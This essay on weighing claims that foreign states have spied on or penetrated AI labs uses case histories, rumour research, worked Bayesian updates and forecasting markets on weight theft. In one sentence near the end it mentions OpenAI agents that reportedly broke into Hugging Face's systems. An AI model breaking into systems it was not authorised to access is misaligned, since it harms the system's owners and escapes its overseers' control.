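In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military spies had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company. The chips looked like an ordinary component and let spies take over the servers remotely, according to *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018). Apple and Amazon had supposedly both found them in 2015. Bloomberg had interviewed 17 unnamed people, including six current or former senior national security officials, three people at Apple and two at Amazon's cloud business.

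This looked like stronger evidence than any published for spies in the AI labs. The sources worked for different organisations, and they described specific victims, a date and a physical object that anyone who owned such a server could look for.

Apple (2018) answered that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about any, and was under no gag order. It also disputed details, saying for example that one of its services used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000. Amazon and Supermicro denied the story too. Apple and Amazon are listed companies and would have risked heavy penalties by lying. Gizmodo quotes an Apple engineer who worked on the company's internal search as saying that nobody had given Apple anything to examine: "No hardware. No chips. No emails."

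The US Department of Homeland Security backed the companies' denials within days, as did Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms' China hack denials* (2018). Having "no reason to doubt" the denials may only mean that these agencies had not seen evidence of a hack themselves. But the director of national intelligence and an official at the National Security Agency (NSA) had no evidence either, according to Pixel Envy (2019).

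Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security researcher whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, then said the story made no sense to him. He had explained to one of the reporters how such a chip could work in theory, and was surprised that "100% of what I described was confirmed by sources", as Wccftech quotes him. Real chips might work the way he described, or the reporters may have put his description to other sources, who agreed that it sounded right. In the second case, some of the technical detail would have come from him and not from anyone who had seen a chip.

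Supermicro hired an outside firm to test a sample of its boards, including the type pictured in the article and boards bought by companies the article named. The firm found no malicious hardware, according to Supermicro (2018). But a sample could miss malicious chips planted on only a few selected boards, and Supermicro paid for the test.

A later review at the company shows that such results can be wrong. In 2024 a board member led an investigation that checked 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around export controls. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) notes that prosecutors believe one of the company's founders was smuggling servers to China at the time. He denies it, but a contractor charged with him has pleaded guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers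 to China*). The smuggling case does not support Bloomberg's story of spies tampering with American technology, because it is about people who sent restricted technology to China.

#### The 2021 follow-up

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with more than 50 sources, a few of them named. Fourteen former officials said the government had been investigating China's use of Supermicro products for much of the previous decade. Five of them said the FBI had obtained warrants to monitor a small group of the company's workers from about 2012, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021). If they are right, the FBI seriously suspected some employees, but that doesn't show that anyone planted a chip. Bloomberg did not withdraw or add to its claims about Apple and Amazon, as Hackett (2021) points out in *Bloomberg’s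 ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*.

Pixel Envy's *Supermicrofragilisticexpialidocious* examines each named source. Mike Janke, a venture capitalist, said two security companies he advised had examined tampered boards and confirmed the chips but weren't allowed to talk about it. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, said a colleague had described the chip to him in October 2018. Bloomberg published its first article that month, so the colleague may have been repeating what he had read. Executives at ten companies and a utility said officials had warned them about Supermicro, but none said they had found anything.

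The NSA told Bloomberg that it "cannot confirm" the new claims, according to Supermicro (2021). This is weaker than a denial, though the agency also stood by its 2018 comments.

Nobody has published a photograph of a malicious chip on a real Supermicro board. Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) argued, less than two months after Bloomberg's first article, that if spies had altered boards in large numbers, a photograph would already have appeared. The argument is much stronger eight years later. Bloomberg said the attack reached almost 30 companies. If each company independently had only a 10% chance of producing public evidence by now, the chance that none had would be about 4%. The true figure is higher, because a government request for secrecy could have silenced many of them at once.

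The story about Apple and Amazon is therefore probably wrong, although it may have grown out of a smaller incident. Apple guessed that the reporters had heard about an infected software driver that it found on one Supermicro server in 2016, an infection it judged to be accidental. Matt Tait, a security researcher, also suspected that briefings about a 2016 problem with Supermicro's software had turned into a story about chips as people retold them.

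### Peter Thiel's questions about Google

In a speech on 14 July 2019, the investor Peter Thiel asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's "Manhattan Project for AI". He also asked whether Google's senior managers considered the company "thoroughly infiltrated" by Chinese intelligence, and whether they had therefore decided to work with the Chinese military, since China would steal the technology anyway (Gruber, 2019). He wanted the FBI and the CIA to put such questions to Google "in a not excessively gentle manner", according to the South China Morning Post.

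Thiel made his claim under his own name but gave no source or evidence. When a television host lightly pressed him for evidence the next day, he said he was "asking questions" (Axios, *A few questions for Peter Thiel*, 2019). He also had interests in the matter, since he sat on the board of Facebook, which competed with Google for advertising, and had co-founded the defence contractor Palantir. Google said that it did not work with the Chinese military.

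President Trump promised to look into the matter. Ten days after the speech, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and the president had done so and were "not aware of any areas" where Google's work with the Chinese government raised concerns (Hendel, 2019, *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*). The Daily Beast reports that they had talked to Google's chief executive, who came to the White House.

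Mnuchin's answer was about what Google did openly in China. He didn't say whether Chinese intelligence had people inside the company, and a conversation with its chief executive could hardly have settled that. Mnuchin's statement is good evidence against Thiel's suggestion of treason but almost none against his suggestion of infiltration.

Linwei Ding's later theft from Google does not prove Thiel right. Ding began copying documents in 2022, so Thiel can't have known about it when he made his claim, and the judge found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. Google's parent company had more than 100,000 employees in 2019. If someone says that spies have infiltrated a company that large, without saying who, when or how, a case that looks like confirmation will probably appear sooner or later.

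### Foreign agents at Twitter

Twitter is a useful comparison because people have claimed that three states had agents there, and only the claim about Saudi Arabia has led to a conviction.

In October 2018 The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter in late 2015 that they believed Saudi Arabia was grooming a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, to spy on users. Twitter investigated and dismissed him but, according to the newspaper, found no evidence that he had given data to the Saudi government.

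Thirteen months later American prosecutors charged Alzabarah and a colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, with acting as Saudi agents. They said Alzabarah had looked up more than 6,000 accounts, and they traced a luxury watch and at least $300,000 to Abouammo. Alzabarah had flown to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him, and he has never stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. The unnamed sources were right about a recruited insider (level 4), although the verdict came nearly seven years after the warning.

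A month after that verdict, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told a Senate committee that the company had also employed at least one agent of China's Ministry of State Security. The FBI had told Twitter's corporate security team, which told Zatko roughly a week before the company fired him, according to Engadget's *Twitter whistleblower says company had Chinese agent on payroll*. The public version of his written complaint mentioned "one or more" agents of a foreign intelligence service but did not name the country. The Washington Times (2022) adds that he had "high confidence" that India had placed someone in the company to follow Twitter's negotiations with the Indian government.

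Zatko's job put him in a good position to hear about such warnings, and lying to the committee would have been a crime. He didn't claim to have caught the agent himself, so his testimony is mainly evidence that the FBI had issued a warning. He also had a grievance, because Twitter had fired him.

Twitter said that the whistleblower's allegations were "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies". But KTVZ's *Twitter is unable to catch and remove foreign agents in its ranks* reports that the company declined to say whether the FBI had warned it about the alleged agent. Twitter could easily have denied the warning if there had been none, so the FBI probably did give one. It is much less certain that the FBI was right about the employee. At the time of the hearing, it was unclear whether the alleged agent still worked at Twitter (KSL's *Twitter whistleblower reveals employees concerned China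 agent could collect user data*), and no public prosecution has followed.

No public confirmation has emerged in the more than four years since the hearing, which should slightly lower a reader's estimate that the claim was true. But in the Saudi case, the charges came almost four years after the officials' warning, and prosecutors had account records and payments as evidence. A Chinese agent who only listened in meetings might have left no such evidence.

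### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

The Washington Post reported on 27 August 2024 that Chinese government hackers had penetrated American internet providers. The report is among the earliest listed in the encyclopedia article *2024 global telecommunications hack*. In September, the Wall Street Journal cited "people familiar with the matter" who said hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into "a handful" of providers, according to Security Affairs' *China-linked group Salt Typhoon hacked US broadband providers and breached wiretap systems*. Investigators called the campaign Salt Typhoon.

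In early October the Journal named Verizon, AT&T and Lumen as victims and reported that the hackers might have reached the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps (SecurityWeek, *China’s Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon*). The three companies did not comment, and the cybersecurity agency CISA had not yet made a specific statement, according to Converge Digest's *WSJ* (2024). Readers that weekend had only the word of unnamed people, which was less than Bloomberg had offered in 2018.

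The government confirmed the intrusions in stages. Later in October the FBI and CISA said they were investigating China's unauthorised access to telephone companies. On 13 November they said that hackers affiliated with China had "compromised networks at multiple telecommunications companies" (CRN, *5 Things To Know On The China-Linked ISP Hack*). TechTarget took this to confirm the Journal's report, but the agencies still named no companies. At the end of December, AT&T and Verizon acknowledged that the hackers had targeted them.

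In January 2025 the Treasury Department sanctioned a man in Shanghai and a company in Sichuan for their part in the campaign. CISA (2025) and agencies from several countries then published a joint warning about Chinese hackers whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon. The warning was based on investigations that ran until July of that year. China has denied involvement.

In September 2024, a spokeswoman for Cisco, which makes network equipment, said there was "at this time" no indication that the Chinese hacking campaign against US telecoms involved its routers. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the hackers had compromised large Cisco routers (KSL's *Chinese hack of US telecoms compromised more firms than previously known*).

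The statement of 13 November came eleven weeks after the Post's story, which is fast for a spy case. The agencies had a practical reason to speak, because many companies had to search their networks for the same hackers. They would not have that reason if they had identified one planted employee at one company. The government would therefore be more likely to confirm that a foreign state had penetrated an AI lab if the state had used a hack that also threatened other companies than if it had recruited a researcher.

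### What separated the confirmed reports

The table compares the five claims as of December 2026. The victims column describes only the first public version of each claim.

| Claim | Victims and dates at first | Traces now public | Official response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on Supermicro boards (2018) | Apple and Amazon, 2015 | None | Agencies backed the companies' denials | Unconfirmed, probably wrong about Apple and Amazon |
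| Chinese infiltration of Google (2019) | Google, no date | None | Mnuchin saw no worrying work with Beijing | Unconfirmed |
| Saudi agent at Twitter (2018) | A named engineer, 2015 | Account records and payments | Charges after 13 months | Confirmed by the conviction of a colleague |
| Chinese agent at Twitter (2022) | Twitter, no name | None | No public confirmation | Unresolved |
| Salt Typhoon (2024) | Unnamed providers, "recent months" | Technical details of the hackers' methods | Confirmation after eleven weeks | Confirmed |

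Naming victims and dates did not distinguish the true reports from the others. Bloomberg's story about Supermicro gave plenty of both, while the Journal's first report on Salt Typhoon named no company. Specific details are useful mainly because they let others check a claim. Apple could search its servers and publish what it found, but Google had nothing specific to look for after Thiel's speech.

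The number of sources was no better guide. Bloomberg had 17 sources and later more than 50, while the Journal cited people familiar with the matter without saying how many.

Physical or forensic traces do match the outcomes, since both confirmed cases have them and the other three have none. But readers of the first reports couldn't see the traces, so traces help settle a claim later but don't help judge it in its first weeks. Their absence is also stronger evidence against a claim about chips, which stay on the board where they can be found, than against a claim about a spy who only listens.

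Claims of hidden compromise are easier to settle, whether true or false, when several organisations can check them. Many companies owned Supermicro servers, and none has publicly shown a spy chip. Telephone companies, security firms and government agencies all had records of the Salt Typhoon intrusions, and they found the hackers. Only Twitter and the FBI could check Zatko's claim about a Chinese agent, and it is still unresolved.

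Newspapers can also check each other's reporting. Within about two months, the Post, the Journal and The New York Times had all published reports on the telephone hacks from their own sources. Pixel Envy found it telling that only the same two Bloomberg journalists had added anything to the Supermicro story by 2021. But a second newspaper isn't essential, because the Times appears to have been alone when it first reported on Alzabarah.

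Official confirmation matches the outcomes almost by definition, because it is largely what makes a case count as confirmed. The accused company's first response is more useful to an early reader. Apple issued a detailed denial that evidence could have disproved, and the story about it has held up badly. The telephone companies didn't comment, and the story about them was true. Twitter attacked Zatko's credibility without addressing the FBI's warning. This suggests giving real weight to a detailed denial and very little to silence, although it is based on only a few companies.

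These are also the cases people remember, so nobody can use them to work out how often such claims are right. Supermicro is famous because of the dispute, and Salt Typhoon because the reports were true. Many false rumours faded without anyone refuting them, and some true ones must have faded too.

With so few cases, a feature can also match the outcomes by luck. A feature assigned to each case by coin toss would have a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in both confirmed cases and none of the other three. Someone who tried 20 such features would have about a 47% chance of finding at least one that matched all five outcomes.

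### Research on anonymously sourced reports

Researchers can measure the accuracy of anonymous reports on subjects where the truth soon comes out. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura (2015) took 501 takeover rumours from newspapers published between 2000 and 2011 and traced each one to the first article that reported it. Someone made a public bid for the company within a year in 33% of cases. The bid came within a month and from a bidder the article had named in only 8.4% of the 501 cases.

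About 92% of the rumours came from anonymous sources. Ahern and Sosyura found no link between anonymity and accuracy, but only about 40 rumours had a named source, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Some named sources were analysts and fund managers, who may have been guessing. Investors still reacted more strongly to anonymous rumours. On average, share prices rose 4.3% on the day of the article and then lost 1.4% over the following ten days, which suggests investors believed the rumours too readily.

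Other features predicted accuracy better. Rumours were more likely to come true if the article gave a price, listed more possible bidders or said talks were already under way, and less likely if it used many words such as "maybe" and "appears". Journalists were right more often if they were older, had studied journalism or specialised in the company's industry.

Rumours about companies with famous brands were less likely to come true. The odds were 1.65 times as high for a company without one of the world's most valuable brands as for a company with one. Ahern and Sosyura suggest that newspapers accept weaker stories about companies that interest many readers. Nobody has tested whether this holds for stories about spies, but if it does, claims about Google or OpenAI deserve some extra doubt.

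Rumours were more accurate when more newspapers covered them on the first day. The Salt Typhoon case fits this pattern, but wide coverage does not always mean that anyone has checked the claim. Craig Silverman's study of viral news, as described in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that many news sites did little or no checking of the claims they repeated. They linked to other reports, which often cited still others, and seldom followed up consistently on how a story turned out.

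The 33% figure is a poor guide to how often claims about spies are true. Buyers have to announce a bid for a listed company, but spies try to stay hidden, so a true claim about them is much less likely to be publicly confirmed within a year. The study also counted a rumour as wrong if real talks broke down before anyone made a bid. About half of the study's articles presented the deal as speculation, while Bloomberg and the Journal presented the intrusions as fact.

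A news organisation's record on one subject may not carry over to another either. According to Talking Biz News, 80% of Bloomberg's takeover rumours came true, the best record in the study. The Journal's figure was about 39%. But Bloomberg published the Supermicro story, and the Journal was right about the telephone companies.

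## How far a forecaster should move

Nobody knows how often claims about hidden spies turn out to be true, so a forecaster has to assume some numbers and check how much the answer depends on them. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of what has happened at any lab.

The calculation needs a question with a definite answer. At any time from 2023 to 2026, did at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have an insider working for the Chinese state (level 4) or Chinese hackers with lasting access to its network (level 5)?

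Suppose the forecaster starts at 60%, or odds of 60 to 40. A former researcher then says that China surely has people inside, but gives no sign of having seen any. There might be a 90% chance that he would say this if he is right, and a 70% chance if he is wrong, because poor security and China's motives are enough to convince him. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.29.

60/40 × 0.9/0.7 = 54/28

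Odds of 54 to 28 are a probability of about 66%, so the guess is worth six percentage points.

*Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) reports a real remark of this kind from October 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher known for his warnings about AI, said he was "90 percent" certain that China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Bhutia mentions no evidence behind the figure. A listener shouldn't simply adopt it, because it includes Coxon's own prior and probably some facts that the listener has already taken into account. His 90% should count for about as much as the guess above if he was inferring it from the labs' weak security, and for far more if he had seen an investigation file.

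The most serious claim is that China copied the weights of an unreleased model from one of the three labs in the same years. Suppose the prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A security engineer then describes the theft under her own name, saying which files she saw leave and when. Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone in her position would have come forward by now if a theft had happened, and a 2% chance that someone would give such an account if none had. The 2% has to cover both lies and honest mistakes, such as misreading a log.

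1/9 × 0.2/0.02 = 10/9

That is a probability of about 53%. The engineer's account raises the forecaster's estimate by 43 percentage points, much more than the researcher's guess did, but the forecaster is still less confident that the theft happened than that the insider is reliable.

No lab's security engineer has publicly given such an account. On the same numbers, that silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.98 and lowers the 10% estimate to as low as about 8%, unless the forecaster already allowed for the silence when choosing 10%.

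### How the results change with other numbers

The table shows where a forecaster ends up after hearing one claim.

| Prior | Ratio 1.29 (a guess) | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 (a first-hand account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 36% | 56% | 81% |
| 60% | 66% | 82% | 94% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

Two people who start at 10% and 60% still disagree by more than 50 percentage points after hearing the guess. They would learn more by comparing the reasons for their priors than by arguing about the person who made the guess.

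For the first-hand account, the false-alarm rate matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 5% instead of 2%, the engineer's account would raise the forecaster's probability from 10% to only 31%. If it were 1%, the probability would rise to 69%.

The answer also depends on which state the question is about. Abdulrahman Alfozan's case at OpenAI barely affects a question about China, but it would matter a good deal if the question about insiders and lasting access had covered "any foreign state". Suppose there is a 30% chance that he worked for Saudi Arabia and, independently, a 60% chance that some lab was penetrated in another way. The chance that at least one is true is then 72%.

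### Where a prior can come from

One approach is to count spies in a comparable project. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that about 0.5% of the people with access to a leading US lab's secrets were leaking them to China in late 2024. Dean calls this roughly consistent with the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees.

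Suppose the three labs together have 3,000 people with such access. If 0.5% of them were spies, there would be about 15, so the presence of at least one would be almost certain. At a tenth of that rate, the chance of at least one would be 78%, and at a hundredth, 14%. A 60% prior, if it covered only insider spies, would correspond to about one spy for every 3,300 people.

We can't infer the right rate from the Manhattan Project. Several of its spies were communists who gave secrets to a wartime ally out of conviction, and few AI researchers are likely to feel that way about Beijing. But China can offer money or put pressure on relatives. The count of known Manhattan Project spies has also risen over the decades, and researchers publicly identified another one at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

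Another approach is to ask experts. In January 2025 Dean's organisers polled ten participants at an online session on AI security. On average, they gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if it tried to select people to avoid this. That implies about 0.36% per researcher, close to Dean's own figure. But the participants had probably read the same reports, and they were asked about a hypothetical project.

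People also cite famous thefts. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* uses the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost more than $50 billion to develop. China stole many of them and built a similar aircraft. The case shows that a determined state can steal from a well-funded defence programme, but it is a poor basis for estimating a probability because the speaker chose it as an example of a successful theft. A fair comparison would also include the programmes that China tried and failed to steal from.

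#### The breaches at US agencies

In late November 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers had breached an unclassified system that the CIA and at least two other US intelligence agencies use to find insights in public and commercial material. *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) says investigators did not know who was responsible. Two of the newspaper's sources said some early signs pointed to China, including the apparent use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released that year.

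*US agency breaches raise alarm* (Pavithran, 2026) adds that The New York Times later linked the tool, Artex, to suspected intrusions at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. The US government has not officially blamed anyone, and China denies involvement. Anyone can download Artex, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 copies exposed on the internet, so its use is only weak evidence that the hackers were Chinese.

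If even the CIA can lose control of a system, a forecaster should hesitate to give any lab a very low chance of a limited breach (level 3). But the people who spoke to The New York Times said the breach had not put classified material at risk. The closest equivalent at a lab would be a staff forum or a website, not the servers that hold the model weights. The breaches are therefore much weaker evidence about levels 5 and 6.

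Labs differ from intelligence agencies in ways that make them easier to penetrate. The agencies keep their main secrets on separate networks and require security clearances. Labs recruit from all over the world, and Dean assumes that about 1,000 people at a leading lab could work with the weights in late 2024. Feith points out that much of America's most sensitive technology was inside government laboratories and classified programmes during the Cold War, but private companies now own a great deal of it.

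Other differences favour the labs. An agency has many more employees and old computer systems to protect, and foreign services have spent decades studying it. A lab can change its rules in weeks. Constantin reports that OpenAI now has "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) describes counterintelligence training at companies such as OpenAI that covers honeypots, in which a spy uses romance or sex to win someone's trust.

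Breaches at the agencies are also more likely to become known than breaches at the labs. Several officials told reporters about the CIA system within a short time, while OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of the news for about 15 months. A forecaster who compared the number of known breaches would therefore tend to think the labs were safer than they are.

Finally, the prior should depend on what was allegedly stolen and when. Dean's definitions imply that stealing a top model's weights means moving terabytes of data, while a kilobyte of text could hold a useful share of a month's best ideas. The prior for a leak of algorithmic secrets should therefore be much higher than the prior for stolen weights. Artex appeared only in 2026, so it can raise the estimated risk for that year but not for 2024, when insiders told the Harris brothers about regular thefts.

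### Counting weak security twice

Most forecasters will use the labs' weak security to set their prior. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarises discussions whose participants thought security at many labs was still closer to that of a university or a startup, and worried about outside hackers, insiders and "undetected compromise". According to TIME's account of the Gladstone report, even the most advanced data centers under construction, including those of OpenAI's Stargate project, are probably vulnerable to theft and sabotage.

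Suppose reading about a lab's weak security raises a forecaster's probability that spies have penetrated it from 30% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. An insider then says, "Our security is a joke, so of course the Chinese are in." If the forecaster applies the 3.5 again, the estimate rises to 84%, although the insider has only repeated evidence the forecaster has already counted.

A simple check is to remove the conclusion from the claim. If "our security is a joke" would have moved the forecaster just as far on its own, the speaker's conclusion that Chinese spies have penetrated the lab adds nothing. It adds evidence only if the speaker may have a reason for believing it besides the weak security.

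### A procedure for a new claim

1. Fix the level, along with the labs, the period and the state. Write the question so that two people who knew all the facts would agree on the answer.
2. Ask how the speaker knows. Decide how likely it is that the speaker saw something, heard about it or inferred it.
3. Find the common origin. Trace the claim back to the earliest person or document, and check whether that evidence is already in the prior.
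4. Estimate the false-alarm rate. Imagine the same speaker, with the same job and interests, in a world where the lab is clean, and ask how likely the claim would be there. If a reporter picked the speaker out of many possible ones, allow for the others too.
5. Update once. Give later repetitions a ratio of 1.
6. Record what would reverse the change. Write down the prior, the ratio and the reason for it, then the news that would cancel or strengthen it.

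The speaker's basis is often unclear, and it is a mistake to handle this by averaging the likelihood ratios for each possible basis. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the speaker is guessing, with the chances of 90% and 70% used above. In the other 20% of cases, the speaker has seen a lab's investigations and would make the claim 50% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false. The ratios are about 1.29 and 10, and a weighted average would wrongly put the combined ratio at about 3.

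The right ratio is only 1.44, which the forecaster gets by averaging the chances before dividing. The chance of hearing the claim is 82% if it is true (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 57% if it is false (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05). Guessers make the claim so readily that someone who makes it is probably a guesser. Starting from 60%, the forecaster should move to 68%, not to the 82% that comes from dividing before averaging.

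#### The Gladstone sentence

Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that all the frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". They don't define the level of penetration, so the forecaster has to choose one. Suppose the question is whether China then had a recruited insider or lasting access at all three labs. The prior has to be lower than for "at least one lab". Suppose it is 30%.

The claim about all the labs rests on one former defense official's judgement. Later versions, including the one in The Washington Times, come from the same report, so they get a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast.

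The false-alarm rate is high, because two security consultants who had spent a year hearing about poor security could easily have reached the same verdict even if one of the labs had not been penetrated. Assuming an 80% chance that they would write the sentence if it was true and a 60% chance if it was false, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and a forecaster who starts at 30% moves to 36%. For the forecaster to reach 95%, the minimum probability for "almost certainly" in official US intelligence reports, the ratio would have to be about 44.

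The forecaster might write down that the estimate should return to 30% if the former defense official turns out to have reasoned from general experience, and rise a great deal if the unredacted report describes a separate case at each lab. The story about unpublished Google research in Chinese universities needs its own calculation because it is about a particular event at a lower level.

#### The "tip of the iceberg" remark

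The former CIA official's remark about the OpenAI bugging case is even vaguer, so the forecaster again has to choose the question. Suppose the question is whether at least one other person at the three labs has worked for a foreign state since 2023, and the prior is 60%.

The official had left the agency and was commenting on an arrest in the news. He may have known of similar cases from his career, but he didn't mention any. The arrest prompted his remark and many others that week, and the forecaster should count it separately from those remarks. The US Department of Justice's charge supports a claim about lax security more than one about foreign agents.

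After an arrest like this, reporters ask former intelligence officers for comment, and many of those officers would probably say that there must be more cases. If the chance of such a remark was 70% with another insider and 65% without one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.08, which raises the estimated probability of another insider from 60% to about 62%. The forecaster should reverse even this small increase if the official explained that he had meant corporate espionage in general, and should make a much larger one if he described a second case.

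### Questions that may never be settled

A forecaster can follow the procedure carefully and never find out who was right. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, don't solve this problem, because someone has to decide which bets won. When the event is a secret theft, traders are mostly betting on whether it will become public.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a state will steal a frontier model's weights next year. Participants in Dean's January 2025 poll gave a 46.9% chance that, if such a theft happened in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. Suppose also that a third of the thefts the government learns of within a month become public before the market closes, and that no others do. A market on public confirmation should then stand at about 6%. Even a trader who knew the theft had happened should pay only about 16 cents for a contract that pays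 a dollar if the theft is publicly confirmed.

An outsider can't work out the chance of theft from the market price without knowing how likely a theft is to be disclosed. A price of 6% fits either a 40% chance of theft with a 16% chance of disclosure, or a 10% chance of theft with a 60% chance of disclosure.

People with the best information also have good reasons not to bet. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* describes companies scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information on prediction markets, where people had bet nearly $10 million in a week on the latest OpenAI model. Someone who knew of a theft through classified intelligence would risk prison as well as dismissal by betting on it.

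#### Events that can stand in for the secret

A better question is about something the public will be able to see. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a ...*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, has unusually detailed rules. An intelligence agency in one of several Western countries can settle the question by blaming a Russian group, and so can sanctions or an indictment that mentions the theft. A statement by the lab or a report by a large security company needs further confirmation. Blaming "state-sponsored actors" is not enough, and neither is the theft of code or training data alone.

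Even these rules don't quite measure spying by a state. A sophisticated Russian criminal gang would count if it broke in over the internet, but an employee would count only if he was acting for Russian interests and not purely for his own gain.

Indictments work well for settling a forecasting question because they have dates and anyone can read the charges. The question should name the charge. "Will a lab employee face charges over spying?" would have caused an argument about Alfozan, since the charge against him covers secret recording and doesn't mention a foreign government. A question about a conviction would avoid counting cases that end without one, but it might take years longer to settle.

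Official attributions are more useful for judging claims of hacking, because governments often blame foreign hackers whom they can't arrest. They also depend on politics. When Fox News asked President Trump about Chinese espionage after the reported breaches at US agencies, he answered, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Pavithran. A government with that attitude might be slow to make an accusation.

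Mandatory reports depend less on anyone's willingness to speak, but they help a forecaster only if the law covers the event and makes the report public. SEC filings are the best candidate for revealing a theft of model weights from a listed company. California's annual summaries, which start in 2027, could settle a forecasting question about how many critical safety incidents developers reported, but not one about a theft that hurt nobody.

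These events can also change the forecaster's estimate of whether the claim is true. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of a Chinese insider or lasting access at 66%, as they did after the researcher's guess. Suppose also that the chance of an indictment for spying for China at one of the labs during 2027 is 15% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. An indictment would raise the estimate to about 97%, while a year without one would lower it only to about 62%. The forecaster can at least use such questions to check their predictions about indictments.

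### Existing forecasts of theft from AI labs

In AI 2027, the best-known forecast, Dean models China stealing the most advanced American model in early 2027 and expects the US government to find out within a month. That date is still ahead, and no lab or government has publicly confirmed such a theft.

The same forecast estimates that 20 people at the leading American company will be leaking secrets to China by December 2026, up from five two years earlier. Nobody can check this, but it fits poorly with the lack of proven cases. If each of the 20 independently had even a 10% chance of being publicly known by now, there would be about a 12% chance that we had heard of none.

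Dean also reports a poll from a November 2024 security workshop in Berkeley, in which 21 of 27 people (78%) agreed that a state actor "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030. The 78% is the share who agreed, not an estimate of the chance of theft. Someone who thought the chance was 55% could have agreed, and so could someone who thought it was 99%.

In December 2024, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 65% chance that someone would steal or leak a frontier lab's weights before 2030 (*Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier ...*). Only six people had contributed forecasts. The question is much broader than espionage because it includes leaks, so a disgruntled employee who posted a model online would count.

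Manifold's market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of ...* is about disclosure. It resolves yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic reveals a cyberattack and says it believes the attackers stole weights. The price was about 41% in May 2026. Two traders, both apparently bots, put the chance lower, at 18% and about 25%. One said that an attack has to succeed and reach the weights, and that the lab then has to announce it, which companies have every incentive not to do.

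The market closes at the end of December 2026. If the monthly chance implied by 41% in May had held, the chance of an announcement in the remaining weeks would be only about 6%. The fall from 41% would mostly reflect the approaching deadline and would not mean that the weights had become safer.

One of the bots also cited AI 2027 as a reason to bet against a theft in 2026, because the scenario puts the theft in 2027. The market price and Dean's forecast are therefore not fully independent, so a forecaster who averaged them would count some of Dean's reasoning twice.

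The Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July ...* concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September 2026, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents had taken any OpenAI weights. Such a loss would not involve a foreign spy, so confirming it would not support the claims of penetration.

| Forecast | Figure | People | Date | Deadline |
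|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's workshop poll: a state will "most likely" steal US weights | 78% agreed | 27 | November 2024 | End of 2029 |
| Metaculus: someone steals or leaks a frontier lab's weights | 65% | 6 | December 2024 | End of 2029 |
| Manifold: authorities or others publicly blame a Russian actor for stealing weights | 50% | 3 | December 2025 | End of 2029 |
| Manifold: a lab announces that a cyberattack took its weights | 41% | 36 | May 2026 | End of 2026 |
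| Metaculus: confirmation that the Hugging Face agents took OpenAI weights | 7% | 14 | September 2026 | End of 2026 |

The 50% for Russia carries almost no information, because new markets on Manifold often start at 50% and three people betting small amounts of play money may not have moved it far. None of the five figures estimates the chance that a foreign service is inside a lab today. At most, they show that people who follow the subject think a theft of weights by 2030 is quite likely, which is a reason to protect the weights now.

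### When to act

A lab can have good reason to improve its security even if it doubts that spies are inside. Suppose that stolen weights would cost it $10 billion and that a new system of controls would cost $100 million and halve the chance of theft. The controls are worth buying if the chance of theft without them is above 2%. At 10%, they would prevent $500 million in losses on average. These numbers leave out the damage to everyone else, which a government would want to include.

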